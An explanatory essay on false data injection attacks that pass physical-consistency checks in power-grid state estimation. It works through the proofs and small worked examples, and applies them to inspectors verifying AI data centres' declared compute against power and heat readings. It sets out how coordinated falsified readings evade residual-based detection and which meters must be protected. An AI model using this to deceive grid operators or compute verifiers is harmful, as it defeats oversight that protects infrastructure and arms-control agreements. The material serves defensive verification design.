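# False data injection attacks that evade physical consistency checks, from power grids to AI facilities

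## How a control centre checks its meters, and why an AI inspector might do the same

A false data injection attack deceives a monitoring system by changing several sensor readings together, so that they still agree with one another and with the physics of the equipment. The idea comes from electric power grids, where operators look for faulty meters by testing whether all the readings fit one physical model of the network. Liu, Ning and Reiter first showed in 2009 that someone who knows the model can falsify a group of readings and still pass the test, and they set out the result in full in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). Researchers working on international agreements about AI have since proposed similar checks for data centres, in which an inspector compares what the computing chips report with the electricity they draw and the heat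 they give off. How far the grid result applies to data centres depends on how the grid test works and who controls the meters.

### What the control centre measures and what it has to work out

A transmission grid joins power stations to consumers through high-voltage lines, which meet at nodes called buses. Meters at the substations measure voltages, the power entering or leaving each bus, and the power flowing along each line. A telemetry network known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries the readings to a control centre. The staff there want to know what would happen if a generator or a line failed in the next few minutes. To calculate this, they need to combine the readings into one coherent picture of the whole network.

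That picture is called the state, and it consists of the few underlying quantities that determine all the readings. The engineer Fred Schweppe defined it as the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. The angle is how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another, and differences in angle drive power along the lines. Conventional meters do not measure angles, so the control centre infers them from the power flows. Phasor measurement units, newer instruments with a satellite clock, do measure angles. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) counts more than 2,500 of these units in North America.

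Working out the state from the readings is called state estimation. In principle it needs only as many well-placed meters as there are unknowns, but grids have many more. With exactly as many readings as unknowns, any set of readings fits some state, even if one meter is broken, so detecting the error takes extra readings. Kundur says in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, a set of university slides, that bad readings can be removed only where the meters provide enough redundancy. Redundancy here means the number of readings, m, minus the number of state quantities, n. One of the standard test networks that Liu and colleagues used has 300 buses and 1,122 meters, which gives it a redundancy of more than 800 in a simplified model with one angle per bus.

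In a very small grid, a generator at A supplies two towns, B and C, over three identical lines: A to B, B to C and A to C. The grid's state consists of two numbers, the angles at B and C relative to A. Three line meters therefore give a redundancy of one, which means that accurate readings must satisfy one equation. Because the lines are identical, that equation is that the flow from A to C equals the sum of the other two. Suppose the true flows are 60 megawatts from A to B, 40 from B to C and 100 from A to C. If the A–B meter sticks at 70, the first two readings add up to 110 while the A–C meter reads 100, so something is wrong. The operator can't tell which meter is faulty from these readings alone, because an error of ten megawatts in any one of them could explain the mismatch.

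### The model, the fit and the alarm

Control centres write the relation between state and readings as z = h(x) + e. Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n state quantities, e the meter errors, and h the measurement model, that is, the equations that say which readings a given state should produce. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, costly to solve, and do not always lead to a solution. Engineers therefore often use a linear approximation, the "DC" power flow model, which leaves voltage magnitudes aside and keeps the angles:

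z = Hx + e

H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. The network's layout and the electrical impedance of its lines determine the entries. Each row belongs to one meter and gives the reading that meter should show for any set of angles.

No state will match all the readings exactly, since every meter has some error. The control centre picks the state that comes closest, and it lets accurate meters count for more than poor ones. This is the weighted least-squares estimate,

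x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are one divided by the variance of each meter's error. The formula minimises the sum of the squared mismatches, each weighted in this way. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the same x̂ is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Multiplying the estimate by H gives the readings the meters should have shown. Subtracting these from the actual readings gives the residual, z − Hx̂, and bad-data detection checks whether it is too large. The control centre usually squares the individual differences, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ². In a university lecture on the method, Kekatos first divides every reading by the standard deviation of its meter, so no separate weights are needed. In those units, if the only errors are ordinary meter noise, the total follows a chi-square distribution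 with m − n degrees of freedom. The fit adjusts n quantities, so it can absorb n independent patterns of error, leaving m − n that can show up in the residual. Operators then choose a false alarm rate they can accept, such as 5%, and read the threshold from the distribution.

The small grid now gets two more meters, one on the generator's output (160 megawatts) and one on town C's consumption (140 megawatts), and each meter's error has a standard deviation of one megawatt. Redundancy rises to three, so a 5% false-alarm rate sets the threshold at 7.8. With the A–B meter stuck at 70 and the other four exactly right, the fit is as follows.

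| Meter | True value (MW) | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–B | 60 | 70 | 62.9 | +7.1 | +8.4 |
| Line B–C | 40 | 40 | 37.9 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Line A–C | 100 | 100 | 100.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Generator output | 160 | 160 | 163.8 | −3.8 | −6.1 |
| Town C | 140 | 140 | 138.8 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

The squared residuals add up to about 71, far over the threshold. The operator uses the last column to identify the faulty meter. Ordinary noise makes residuals vary more for some meters than for others, because the fit follows some meters more closely, so the operator divides each residual by the spread that the model predicts for it. The operator then suspects the meter with the largest normalized residual. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues trace to Schweppe, the operator removes that meter, re-estimates the state from the rest, and repeats until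 the test passes. Here one round is enough, because the other four meters agree perfectly without the A–B meter, and the estimate returns to the true flows.

### A method built for faults

Kekatos credits the statistical form of state estimation to a three-part paper that Schweppe and colleagues published in January 1970. They wanted to protect against faulty equipment. *Static state estimation in electric power systems* (Schweppe and Handschin, 1974) lists the problems an estimator has to deal with, none of them deliberate: small random errors in metering and communication, uncertain values for the network's properties, bad data from transients and from failed meters or links, and wrong reports about which switches and circuit breakers are open.

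Power engineers knew that some combinations of faults could still mislead this check. Suppose that two meters in the small grid fail together, so that the A–B line reads 70 instead of 60 and the generator reads 180 instead of 160. The alarm sounds as before, but the largest normalized residual now belongs to the A–C line, whose meter is working, while the faulty A–B meter has the smallest of all five. The operator removes the A–C reading. The test fails again, and this time the largest residual belongs to town C, whose meter is also working. With both good meters gone, the remaining three readings (70, 40 and 180) fit each other exactly, so the alarm stops and the control centre has a wrong estimate with a residual of zero.

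Engineers call such errors interacting bad data, and in the 1980s they developed better ways of identifying them. Liu and colleagues describe two families of methods. Hypothesis-testing identification selects suspect readings by their normalized residuals and then runs a statistical test on each one. Combinatorial optimisation decides which readings to reject by considering the whole set together. Liu and colleagues point out that neither family covers deliberate falsification, even though a set of coordinated lies is a case of interacting errors. Both are methods of *identification*, which begins only after *detection*. All of them still detect bad data by comparing the residual with a threshold, so false readings that don't raise the residual give the operator no reason to start looking.

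### An inspector in place of the control centre

The AI version begins with a rule about computation. Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and several proposals for regulating AI use that number as a threshold. A US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a stronger case, in which states such as the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs. Each side has an incentive to cheat and a government's resources to do it with, so each wants evidence about the other's data centres.

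The host operates the monitored facility and may want to hide activity there; papers also call it the operator or the prover. The verifier is the outside party that checks the host's declarations. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the host keeps a registry of what its chips have been doing, the verifier confirms the entries, and the host then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, divides the job in a similar way. The verifier has to establish that the declared workloads are what the host says they are, for instance by rerunning random portions of them on secure machines, and that the same chips did nothing else. Physical measurements are needed because the host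 may also run computation that it does not declare, known as covert computation.

An inspector can check a facility's declared work against at least three kinds of reading. The first is telemetry, which is what the facility's own chips, servers and building systems report about themselves, such as how busy each processor was. The second is the electrical power drawn by the computing equipment (the IT load). Every operation uses energy, so this power should bear some relation to the declared work. The third is the heat that the cooling system removes, since almost all of the IT load turns into heat. Cooling also uses electricity and, together with conversion losses, makes up most of the facility's overhead, the electricity that doesn't go to computing. If the facility is reporting honestly, its readings should agree along this whole chain, much as the flows on a grid agree around a loop.

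The published proposals mention this kind of cross-check but do not develop it far. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a verifier could compare measured power with observations of cooling equipment, electrical infrastructure and heat emissions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, lists power measurements as a way to test whether other reported metrics are consistent. Off-chip measurement in general has wider support. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that four include it, while seven provide for on-site inspectors. The monitored facility they consider technically sufficient has inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and re-running of declared work,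 and its chips are to be switched off if doubt remains.

### Who holds the meters

The two checks are similar enough for the comparison to be useful, but they face different adversaries. On a grid, the organisation that owns the meters also suffers if they are wrong, and the attacker comes from outside. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker has a hard job. The attacker needs the network's current configuration, which changes with every maintenance outage and equipment failure and normally exists only inside the control centre. The attacker must also either reach the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. Evading a check that uses the full nonlinear model is harder still. El Mrabet and Ranganathan note that an undetectable attack then requires the operator's own estimate of the state, which an outsider can hardly obtain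 in practice.

A host faces none of these obstacles unless someone imposes them. It owns the sensors, keeps the wiring diagrams and calibration records, and knows which workload ran on which machine. The verifier may have to learn much of the measurement model from the host. In a grid, this would be like having the attacker run the control centre while a visitor performs the residual test. Adding more host-owned sensors does not obviously help, because m increases but the host still controls every reading.

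Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that telemetry such as utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and memory-traffic records comes from silicon the operator controls. Trusting it would require tamper-resistant ways of reading it, which do not yet exist. Their analysis therefore assumes a trusted power meter, one whose reading the host cannot change, placed on the power supply and separate from the chips. They also have to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a power meter alone cannot confirm that.

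A verifier could still waste a trusted meter by copying the grid procedure too closely. That procedure removes the reading with the largest normalized residual, regardless of who controls the meter. If one genuine meter disagrees with a dozen false ones that agree among themselves, the genuine one may well look faulty, as the A–C line did in the small grid. The verifier would have to exempt the trusted meter from removal and ask the host to explain any disagreement with it. A genuine reading also covers only the cable the meter sits on, which is why Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators as well.

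## The proof that false readings consistent with the physics pass the check

When two meters in the small grid failed together, the alarm still sounded, but the operator then removed good readings by mistake. An attacker who chooses the false values can avoid setting off the alarm at all. Liu and colleagues prove this for the linear model in a few lines of algebra, using only the control centre's own estimation formula.

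### The theorem line by line

Let z be the genuine readings, ordinary meter error included, and let a be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to them, with a zero for every meter left alone. The control centre receives

z_a = z + a

The theorem concerns attacks that add a = Hc to the meter readings, where c is any list of n numbers. Since H turns a state into readings, Hc is the change the meters would show if the state had really changed by c.

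The control centre, unaware of a, applies its usual formula:

x̂_bad = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + a) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa

The formula is linear, so the result is the honest estimate x̂ plus a term that depends on a alone. Putting Hc in place of a turns that term into (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c. A matrix multiplied by its own inverse cancels out, which leaves c:

x̂_bad = x̂ + c

The estimated state has therefore shifted by exactly the amount the attacker chose. The residual is

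z_a − Hx̂_bad = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as the genuine readings would have given. If the genuine readings pass the test, meaning ‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ, the false ones pass too.

The proof doesn't limit the size of c, so the attacker can make the error in the estimated state as large as they like without affecting the result of this test. The weights W drop out, so knowing each meter's accuracy better wouldn't help the operator detect the attack. The ordinary meter noise remains in the readings, so the attacker doesn't have to know or imitate it, and the attack makes the residual neither too large nor suspiciously small. If the unaltered readings would have set off a false alarm, the falsified ones will too.

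Conversely, false readings that leave the residual unchanged must be consistent with the physics. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) writes the residual as S times the readings, where the matrix S depends only on H and the meter variances, and notes that SH = 0. Adding a to the readings adds Sa to the residual, and Sa is zero only when a has the form Hc. Any other a changes the residual, although the change may be small. Liu and colleagues prove an equivalent statement as a separate theorem. The falsifications that leave the residual unchanged therefore span n independent directions, one for each state quantity, and the redundancy m − n is the number of remaining independent directions, which do change it.

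### Three buses, two angles and one loop

The triangle of identical lines from the previous section is enough to show this in numbers. Anwar and Mahmood (2014), in *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack*, also use a three-bus grid to introduce the attack. Here the buses have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and every line coefficient is 10, so the flow on a line is ten times the difference in angle between its ends. With both angles measured from bus 1, let bus 2 stand at −0.02 radians and bus 3 at −0.05. The flows are then P12 = 0.2, P23 = 0.3 and P13 = 0.5, where one unit might be 100 megawatts. H has three rows and two columns:

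| Reading | Coefficient of the bus 2 angle | Coefficient of the bus 3 angle |
|---|---|---|
| P12 | −10 | 0 |
| P13 | 0 | −10 |
| P23 | 10 | −10 |

The loop equation is again P12 + P23 = P13, because the angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is the same by either route. Suppose an attacker wants line 1–3 to appear to carry 0.8. The table compares changing that reading alone with changing P23 as well.

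| Line | True flow | Readings, P13 raised alone | Best fit | Residual | Readings, P13 and P23 raised | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With P13 raised alone, the norm of the residual (the square root of the summed squares) is 0.173. If each meter has a standard deviation of 0.02, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 0.039, so this residual triggers the alarm. Raising P23 to 0.6 as well brings the norm to zero. The attacker has then changed the readings (P12, P13, P23) by (0, 0.3, 0.3), which equals H times a shift of −0.03 in the angle at bus 3. The control centre's estimate of that angle moves from −0.05 to −0.08, and it calculates that bus 3 is consuming 1.4 units of power when the true figure is 0.8.

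Adding meters would force the attacker to falsify more readings. If the operator also measures the power entering or leaving each bus, there are six readings and the redundancy rises from one to four. The same shift of −0.03 then requires false values on five meters, the two on the lines and the three at the buses. The bus meters must show an extra 0.3 of output at bus 1, an extra 0.3 at bus 2 and an extra 0.6 of consumption at bus 3. The residual is still zero. The additional meters protect the grid only if there are some that the attacker cannot alter.

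The triangle has one loop and so one equation to check. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that larger grids have one equation for each independent loop, given a linear model with a flow meter on every line. The residual test checks only whether the weighted flows around each loop sum to zero. Each flow is weighted by its line's reactance (the part of the impedance that matters in this model) and given a sign for its direction. The number of independent loops is the number of lines minus the number of buses, plus one.

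If a line belongs to no loop, such as a single line to a remote town, no other flow reading constrains its reading, so an attacker can set it to anything. Li and colleagues also find that the attacker doesn't need the full matrix H. Knowing the relative properties of the lines within each interlinked part of the network is enough. In the triangle, an attacker who knew that the three lines were alike, but not that their coefficient was 10, could still raise P13 and P23 by equal amounts and pass the check, but couldn't tell how far the estimated angle would move.

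### Why better tests for correlated errors did not help

According to Liu and colleagues, the methods for handling interacting bad data fail because they all assume that bad readings make the squared differences between readings and estimates large. This assumption is false when a = Hc.

The theorem shows that the attack leaves each residual unchanged, not only their total. Any method that uses only the residuals therefore produces the same output as it would without the attack, whether it normalizes them, ranks them or looks for patterns among them. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) shows the same cancellation for a test that looks only at the largest residual.

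Leaving out meters at random and fitting the state again would not expose the attack either. Leaving out a meter deletes one row of H and the matching entry of a, and the remaining entries still equal the remaining rows of H times the same c. As long as enough meters are left to determine the state, any subset of the falsified readings leads to the same false state. In the triangle, the operator can ignore any one of the three readings 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 and still get −0.08 for bus 3.

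Some blind spots in the residual test were already known, and Liu and colleagues cite work by Wu and Liu from 1989 on errors in the network map that the test fails to detect. Their claimed contribution is a systematic way for attackers, including those with limited access, to construct undetected errors.

### Using the error that the threshold tolerates

A real threshold has to leave room for ordinary meter error, and the attacker can use part of that room. Liu and colleagues call this a generalized false data injection attack. The falsehood a now only has to be close to some Hc. If x̂ + c is the estimate that the control centre obtains from the falsified readings, then

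‖z_a − Hx̂_bad‖ = ‖(z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc)‖ ≤ ‖z − Hx̂‖ + ‖a − Hc‖

The inequality means that the new residual can exceed the old one by at most ‖a − Hc‖, the size of the inconsistent part of the falsehood. The unused part of the threshold is τ_a = τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖, so any falsehood with ‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τ_a is sure to pass. Some falsehoods with a larger inconsistent part also pass, when that part happens to offset the meter noise, but the attacker can't count on this without knowing the noise.

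This matters most to an attacker who has access to too few meters for an exact Hc. In the triangle, suppose the attacker can change only P13 and the other readings contain no error. Changing P13 by d produces a residual with norm d/√3, so the attacker can add up to 0.068 before the norm reaches the threshold of 0.039. The estimated flow on the line then rises by two thirds of that, from 0.5 to about 0.545. The exact attack moved the estimate by 0.3 and could have moved it further.

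Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the possible error in the estimated state has no upper limit if the meters in reach permit an exact Hc. Otherwise, the error is at most τ_a√λ_max, where λ_max depends on the network, the meter weights and the set of meters in reach. A stricter threshold therefore reduces the error a generalized attack can cause, but it also produces more false alarms and has no effect on an exact attack.

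The same inequality shows how well the attacker must know the grid. An attacker who works from a slightly wrong matrix H′ adds H′c instead of Hc, and the difference, (H′ − H)c, makes the readings inconsistent. This error grows in proportion to c, so an attacker with an inaccurate matrix is more likely to pass the check with a small change than with a large one. Suppose the attacker believes that line 2–3 in the triangle has a coefficient of 12. To shift the angle at bus 3 by −0.03, the attacker adds 0.3 to P13 and 0.36 to P23. The residual norm is 0.035, just under the threshold. A shift twice as large raises it to 0.069, which triggers the alarm.

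### The nonlinear case as distance from a surface

The triangle's three readings can serve as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points that satisfy P12 + P23 = P13 form a plane, and the norm of the residual is the distance from the readings to that plane. Raising P13 alone by 0.3 leaves the point 0.173 off the plane. Raising both P13 and P23 by 0.3 moves the point farther, by 0.42, but within the plane, so its distance from the plane stays at zero.

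The full alternating-current equations bend the plane into a curved surface. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, call it the measurement manifold and define it as the set of all readings h(x) that some state x could produce. Their residual is

r(z) = min over x of (z − h(x))ᵀR⁻¹(z − h(x))

where R contains the variances of the meter errors. Once each reading has been divided by the standard deviation of its meter, r(z) is the squared distance from the readings to the nearest point on the surface. The alarm depends on that distance alone. It carries no information about where on the surface the nearest point lies, so readings can travel any distance along the surface without raising it.

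Xiao and Weng turn this into a condition for remaining undetected. Let g be any procedure that turns genuine readings into false ones, let α be the false-alarm rate, and let T be the threshold for the squared distance. The condition is

Probability(squared distance from g(z) to the surface < T) ≥ 1 − α

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, honest readings fall within the threshold 95% of the time, so the false readings must do so at least as often. An operator who watches only the alarm then sees no increase in how often it goes off. The condition does not depend on how the attacker produced the false readings or what the attacker knew. The theorem of Liu and colleagues gives one way to meet it for a flat surface.

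Curvature makes the attacker's task harder. In a slightly more realistic version of the triangle, with fixed voltages and lossless lines, the flow on a line is 10 times the sine of the angle difference. For the small angles used so far, the sine is almost equal to the angle, so adding 0.3 to both readings still passes easily. If the grid carries about ten times as much power, with bus 2 at −0.2 radians and bus 3 at −0.5, and the attacker aims for −0.8 at bus 3, the linear recipe adds 3.0 to both P13 and P23. This puts the readings about 0.25 away from the curved surface, roughly six times the threshold. To stay on the surface, the attacker has to add 2.38 to P13 and 2.69 to P23. These amounts are no longer equal, and they depend on the grid's original angles.

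In general the attacker needs

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

which *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) gives as the nonlinear counterpart of a = Hc. At the state x̂ + c, the falsified readings leave the same residual as the genuine ones left at x̂. The estimator might find a state that fits better still, but that would only lower the residual, so readings that passed before will still pass. The main difference from the linear case is the x̂ in the formula. In the linear model one falsehood works at any moment while the network stays the same. On a curved surface the attacker also has to know the current state, at least for the part of the grid that the falsehood involves.

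Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same two cases in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. They write that a change designed with the linear model will not in general pass a nonlinear test, whereas one designed with the nonlinear equations leaves the chi-square statistic and each residual unchanged. They limit this to a single snapshot of the grid. Li and colleagues also extend their loop rule. The readings on each line determine the ratio between the voltages at its two ends, and these ratios must multiply to one around any closed loop. Under some technical conditions, noise-free readings that satisfy this for every loop have a residual of exactly zero.

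Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, point out that buses where nobody generates or consumes power also give the defender some help. The operator knows without any meter that the power flowing into such a bus equals the power flowing out. An attacker can't falsify that fact, so they have to falsify other readings until the false data is consistent with it.

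### Consistent, plausible and true

Readings are consistent if some state of the grid could have produced them, and true if the actual state did. The residual test checks consistency, so it accepts both 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, 0.6, 0.8. It works as a test of truth for accidental faults because random errors in a few meters very rarely produce consistent readings. But an attacker can deliberately choose false readings that are consistent, and then the readings alone can't be used to tell the false state from the real one.

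An operator can still check whether the state is plausible. *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) argues that a control centre would doubt a very large false change, because it has load forecasts and knows roughly how demand is distributed across the network. A jump in consumption at bus 3 from 0.8 to 1.4 could well attract attention. The same paper considers it risky to falsify a power station's output, because the station is in close contact with the control centre. Hoque and colleagues also distinguish between comparing a state with the grid's usual operating states and testing the residual. All these checks use information from outside the current set of readings, such as past demand or a telephone call. A forecast can make a large false change implausible, but it doesn't rule out a small one. It also depends on the accuracy of past data, so if the false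 readings began before the operator started collecting that data, they become part of what looks normal.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious about the practical meaning of their theorem in their 2011 article than in their 2009 conference paper. In the 2009 paper, they say that an attacker who knows the power system's configuration can bypass all existing detection techniques, and they warn that later stages of grid control might amplify the errors and cause blackouts over large areas. They mention the attacker's need for knowledge and access, but more briefly than in 2011. In the 2011 article, they restrict the claim to techniques that use the linear model. They acknowledge that this model loses accuracy in large power systems, so an attack based on it may have limited effect there, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. They conclude that such attacks "do not pose immediate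 threats to our power grids".

Those caveats concern what the attacker can access and know, and they don't change the algebra. Access is the greater obstacle, because the attacker has to alter the reading of every meter where Hc is not zero, except for discrepancies small enough to stay within the threshold. Not knowing the model is less of an obstacle. Xiao and Weng show in simulation that an attacker can learn the shape of the surface from past readings, using the general form of the power equations but none of the grid's line data. Their proof that false readings built this way pass the check assumes a perfect reconstruction of the readings, which a finite record doesn't provide. In their tests, the detectors caught more of the attacks when the shifts were larger, the record was shorter or fewer meters were falsified.

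## Proofs about partial control: which meters must be out of the attacker's reach

An attacker who can reach only some of the meters needs a false state that leaves the readings of all the others unchanged. Suppose the attacker can change k of the m meters, and let H_U be the rows of H that belong to the meters out of reach. A hidden change exists if

H_U c = 0 for some c other than zero

and not otherwise. Such a c exists exactly when H_U has a rank below n, which means that the untouched meters can't determine the state by themselves.

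Liu and colleagues test the same condition from the attacker's side. They form the matrix B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I, for which Ba = 0 exactly when a = Hc, and keep only the k columns for the meters the attacker can reach. If the rank of those columns is less than k, infinitely many false data injections evade the check, but if it equals k, none do.

B has rank m − n, so whenever k exceeds m − n, the k columns are linearly dependent and an undetectable false injection always exists. Equivalently, fewer than n meters remain untouched, which is too few to determine n unknowns. This holds wherever the meters are placed. An attacker who controls fewer meters may still succeed. In the 300-bus test network, the theorem guarantees success to an attacker who controls any 830 of the 1,122 meters, but a handful of well-chosen ones may be enough, because each angle affects only the readings at its own bus,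 on the lines that meet there and at the neighbouring buses. Its column in H is therefore mostly zeros.

In the triangle with three line meters, m − n is one. An attacker who reaches two meters can always hide some false data, but which false data they can hide depends on which meter the operator can trust. The true flows are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Trusted meter | What the attacker can shift | Example of false readings (P12, P13, P23) |
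|---|---|---|
| P12 | The angle at bus 3 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 |
| P13 | The angle at bus 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| P23 | Both angles, by the same amount | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 |

All three sets of readings satisfy the loop equation, so the residual is zero. If any two meters are trusted, the equation determines what the third should read, and the attacker can falsify that reading only by an amount small enough to pass as ordinary meter noise.

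The table also shows that one trusted meter limits the attacker, though it does not stop every attack. If P13 is genuine, the attacker can't alter the estimated angle at bus 3. Liu and colleagues distinguish attackers who will accept any error in the estimate from those who want a particular error, which is harder to produce. If the operator can verify the state variables the attacker isn't targeting, the attacker has to leave those unchanged, and only one set of false readings will produce the chosen error. The attack is then possible only if the attacker controls every meter whose reading must change.

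### Protecting enough meters to fix the state

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) applied the same reasoning to defence. It showed that protecting a set of basic measurements, meaning n meters whose rows of H have rank n, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Protecting them is sufficient because they determine the state by themselves, so if they show no change, c is zero and so is Hc. It is necessary because if the rows of the protected meters have a lower rank, some nonzero c leaves all those meters unchanged.

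The rank of the protected meters' rows matters as well as their number. A four-bus network in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* by Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson (2010) has three unknown angles and five meters. One meter measures the power entering the grid at bus 1, two measure the flow on line 1–2 from its opposite ends, and the others measure the flows on lines 1–3 and 2–4. An operator could protect every meter except the one on line 2–4 and still be open to attack, because the angle at bus 4 appears in none of the four protected rows, which leaves them with a rank of only two. Protecting three meters is enough if their rows have a rank of three, for example one flow meter on each line.

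Bobba and colleagues also consider measuring or verifying some state quantities independently, as a secure phasor measurement unit would. In the triangle, trusted measurements of the angle at bus 3 and of P12 fix the whole state. Trusted measurements of that angle and P13 don't, because P13 is the angle multiplied by −10.

Protecting n meters is expensive in a large grid. In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg (2010) point out that meters capable of encryption seemed to be rare and cost money to install. They therefore look for the best places to put a limited number, adding protection step by step wherever it blocks the most attacks that take little effort. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes similar algorithms for choosing which meters to protect and where to place secure phasor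 units.

The theorem of Bobba and colleagues requires readings that the attacker can't change by any means, so whether a meter counts as protected depends on the attacker. Encryption stops an outsider who alters readings on their way to the control centre, but not someone who is authorised to operate the meter or who changes the conditions at the sensor so that an uncompromised device sends a misleading value. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) describes information security in general as ineffective against authorised insiders and attacks on the physical process.

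### How many readings one falsehood takes

Where full protection is out of reach, an operator may still want to know which readings are easiest to falsify. Sandberg and colleagues define a security index for this purpose. For a chosen reading number k (here a position in the list, not the number of meters in the attacker's reach), it is the fewest readings that have to change together if that one changes and the residual does not:

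α_k = minimum over c of ‖Hc‖₀, subject to (Hc)_k = 1

Here ‖·‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The 1 in the constraint only sets the scale, because any nonzero multiple of a hidden falsehood is also a hidden falsehood.

In the triangle with three line meters, changing one reading alone breaks the loop equation, but a suitable change to a second reading restores it, so each meter has an index of 2. If the operator also measures the power at each bus, there are six meters. Each of the six readings stays unchanged only at a different ratio between the two angle shifts, so an undetected attack can leave at most one reading unchanged. Every meter's index therefore rises to 5, and the five-meter attack in the previous section was the smallest possible.

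Five is also the largest index possible with a redundancy of m − n = 4. No index can exceed m − n + 1, because an attacker can always choose c so that n − 1 other readings stay the same. Many indices are well below this limit, as they are in the four-bus network.

| Network | Reading | Redundancy | Security index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, three meters | Any | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle, six meters | Any | 4 | 5 |
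| Four buses, five meters | Flow on line 2–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Four buses, five meters | Power at bus 1, or flow on line 1–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Four buses, five meters | Flow on line 1–2, at either end | 2 | 3 |

To falsify the power reading at bus 1, an attacker only has to change that reading and the flow reading on line 1–3. Engineers usually judge how well other meters back up a reading by how many of them contribute to its estimated value. By that standard the bus 1 reading looks secure, because four of the five readings feed into its estimate. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the usual analysis of redundancy is not a suitable measure of security.

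Sandberg and colleagues add a second index for the total size of the changes, since large changes can push the readings into the range where the linear model fails. To raise P13 in the triangle by 0.3, the attacker must add a total of at least 0.6 of false power with three meters, and 1.5 with six. In their examples, high redundancy forces large changes, but the number of falsified meters can still be fairly small.

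Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2014) prove in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that finding the exact index for an arbitrary H is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They also identify easy cases, such as a grid with a full set of meters. The difficulty does little to protect the operator, because an attacker needs only a small falsehood, not the smallest one. Every column of H is a hidden falsehood, and the column with the fewest nonzero entries usually comes close to the minimum.

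The index also counts each meter as a separate effort to corrupt, but in practice a remote terminal unit in each substation collects the local readings and sends them on together. Dán and Sandberg therefore also count the units an attacker must control. Suppose that in the six-meter triangle each unit sends its own bus's power reading, the unit at bus 1 also sends P12 and P13, and the unit at bus 2 also sends P23. The attacker still has to falsify five readings, but can do so by controlling only the units at buses 1 and 2.

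This grouping can help the defender too. Protecting the unit at bus 1 secures two independent line readings, which are enough to protect the whole triangle. Dán and Sandberg prove that under full protection every unprotected substation must have at least one protected neighbour. Otherwise the attacker could shift the angle at that substation by falsifying only readings from unprotected units. The rule is necessary but not sufficient. Protecting only the unit at bus 3 satisfies it, since bus 3 borders both others, but that unit sends a single reading and the state has two unknowns.

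### Readings that follow one another in time

So far each set of readings has stood alone. An operator who knows how the system changes from one moment to the next can also check whether a series of readings could have occurred in that order. Let x(t) be the state at step t and y(t) the readings. Without interference, and leaving known inputs aside,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t)

where A describes how the state evolves and C plays the part of H. Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse attackers who can add false amounts to the readings, to the process itself, or to both. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows A, C and the full state at all times.

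A static monitor examines each moment separately, while a dynamic monitor uses A and the whole history of readings. The residual test in a control centre is a static monitor. It can't detect tampering that affects only the process and not the meters, because the readings are still consistent with whatever state the process ends up in. A dynamic monitor can detect such tampering unless the resulting history of readings matches one that an undisturbed system could have produced from some starting state, which is the exact condition for an attack to be undetectable over time.

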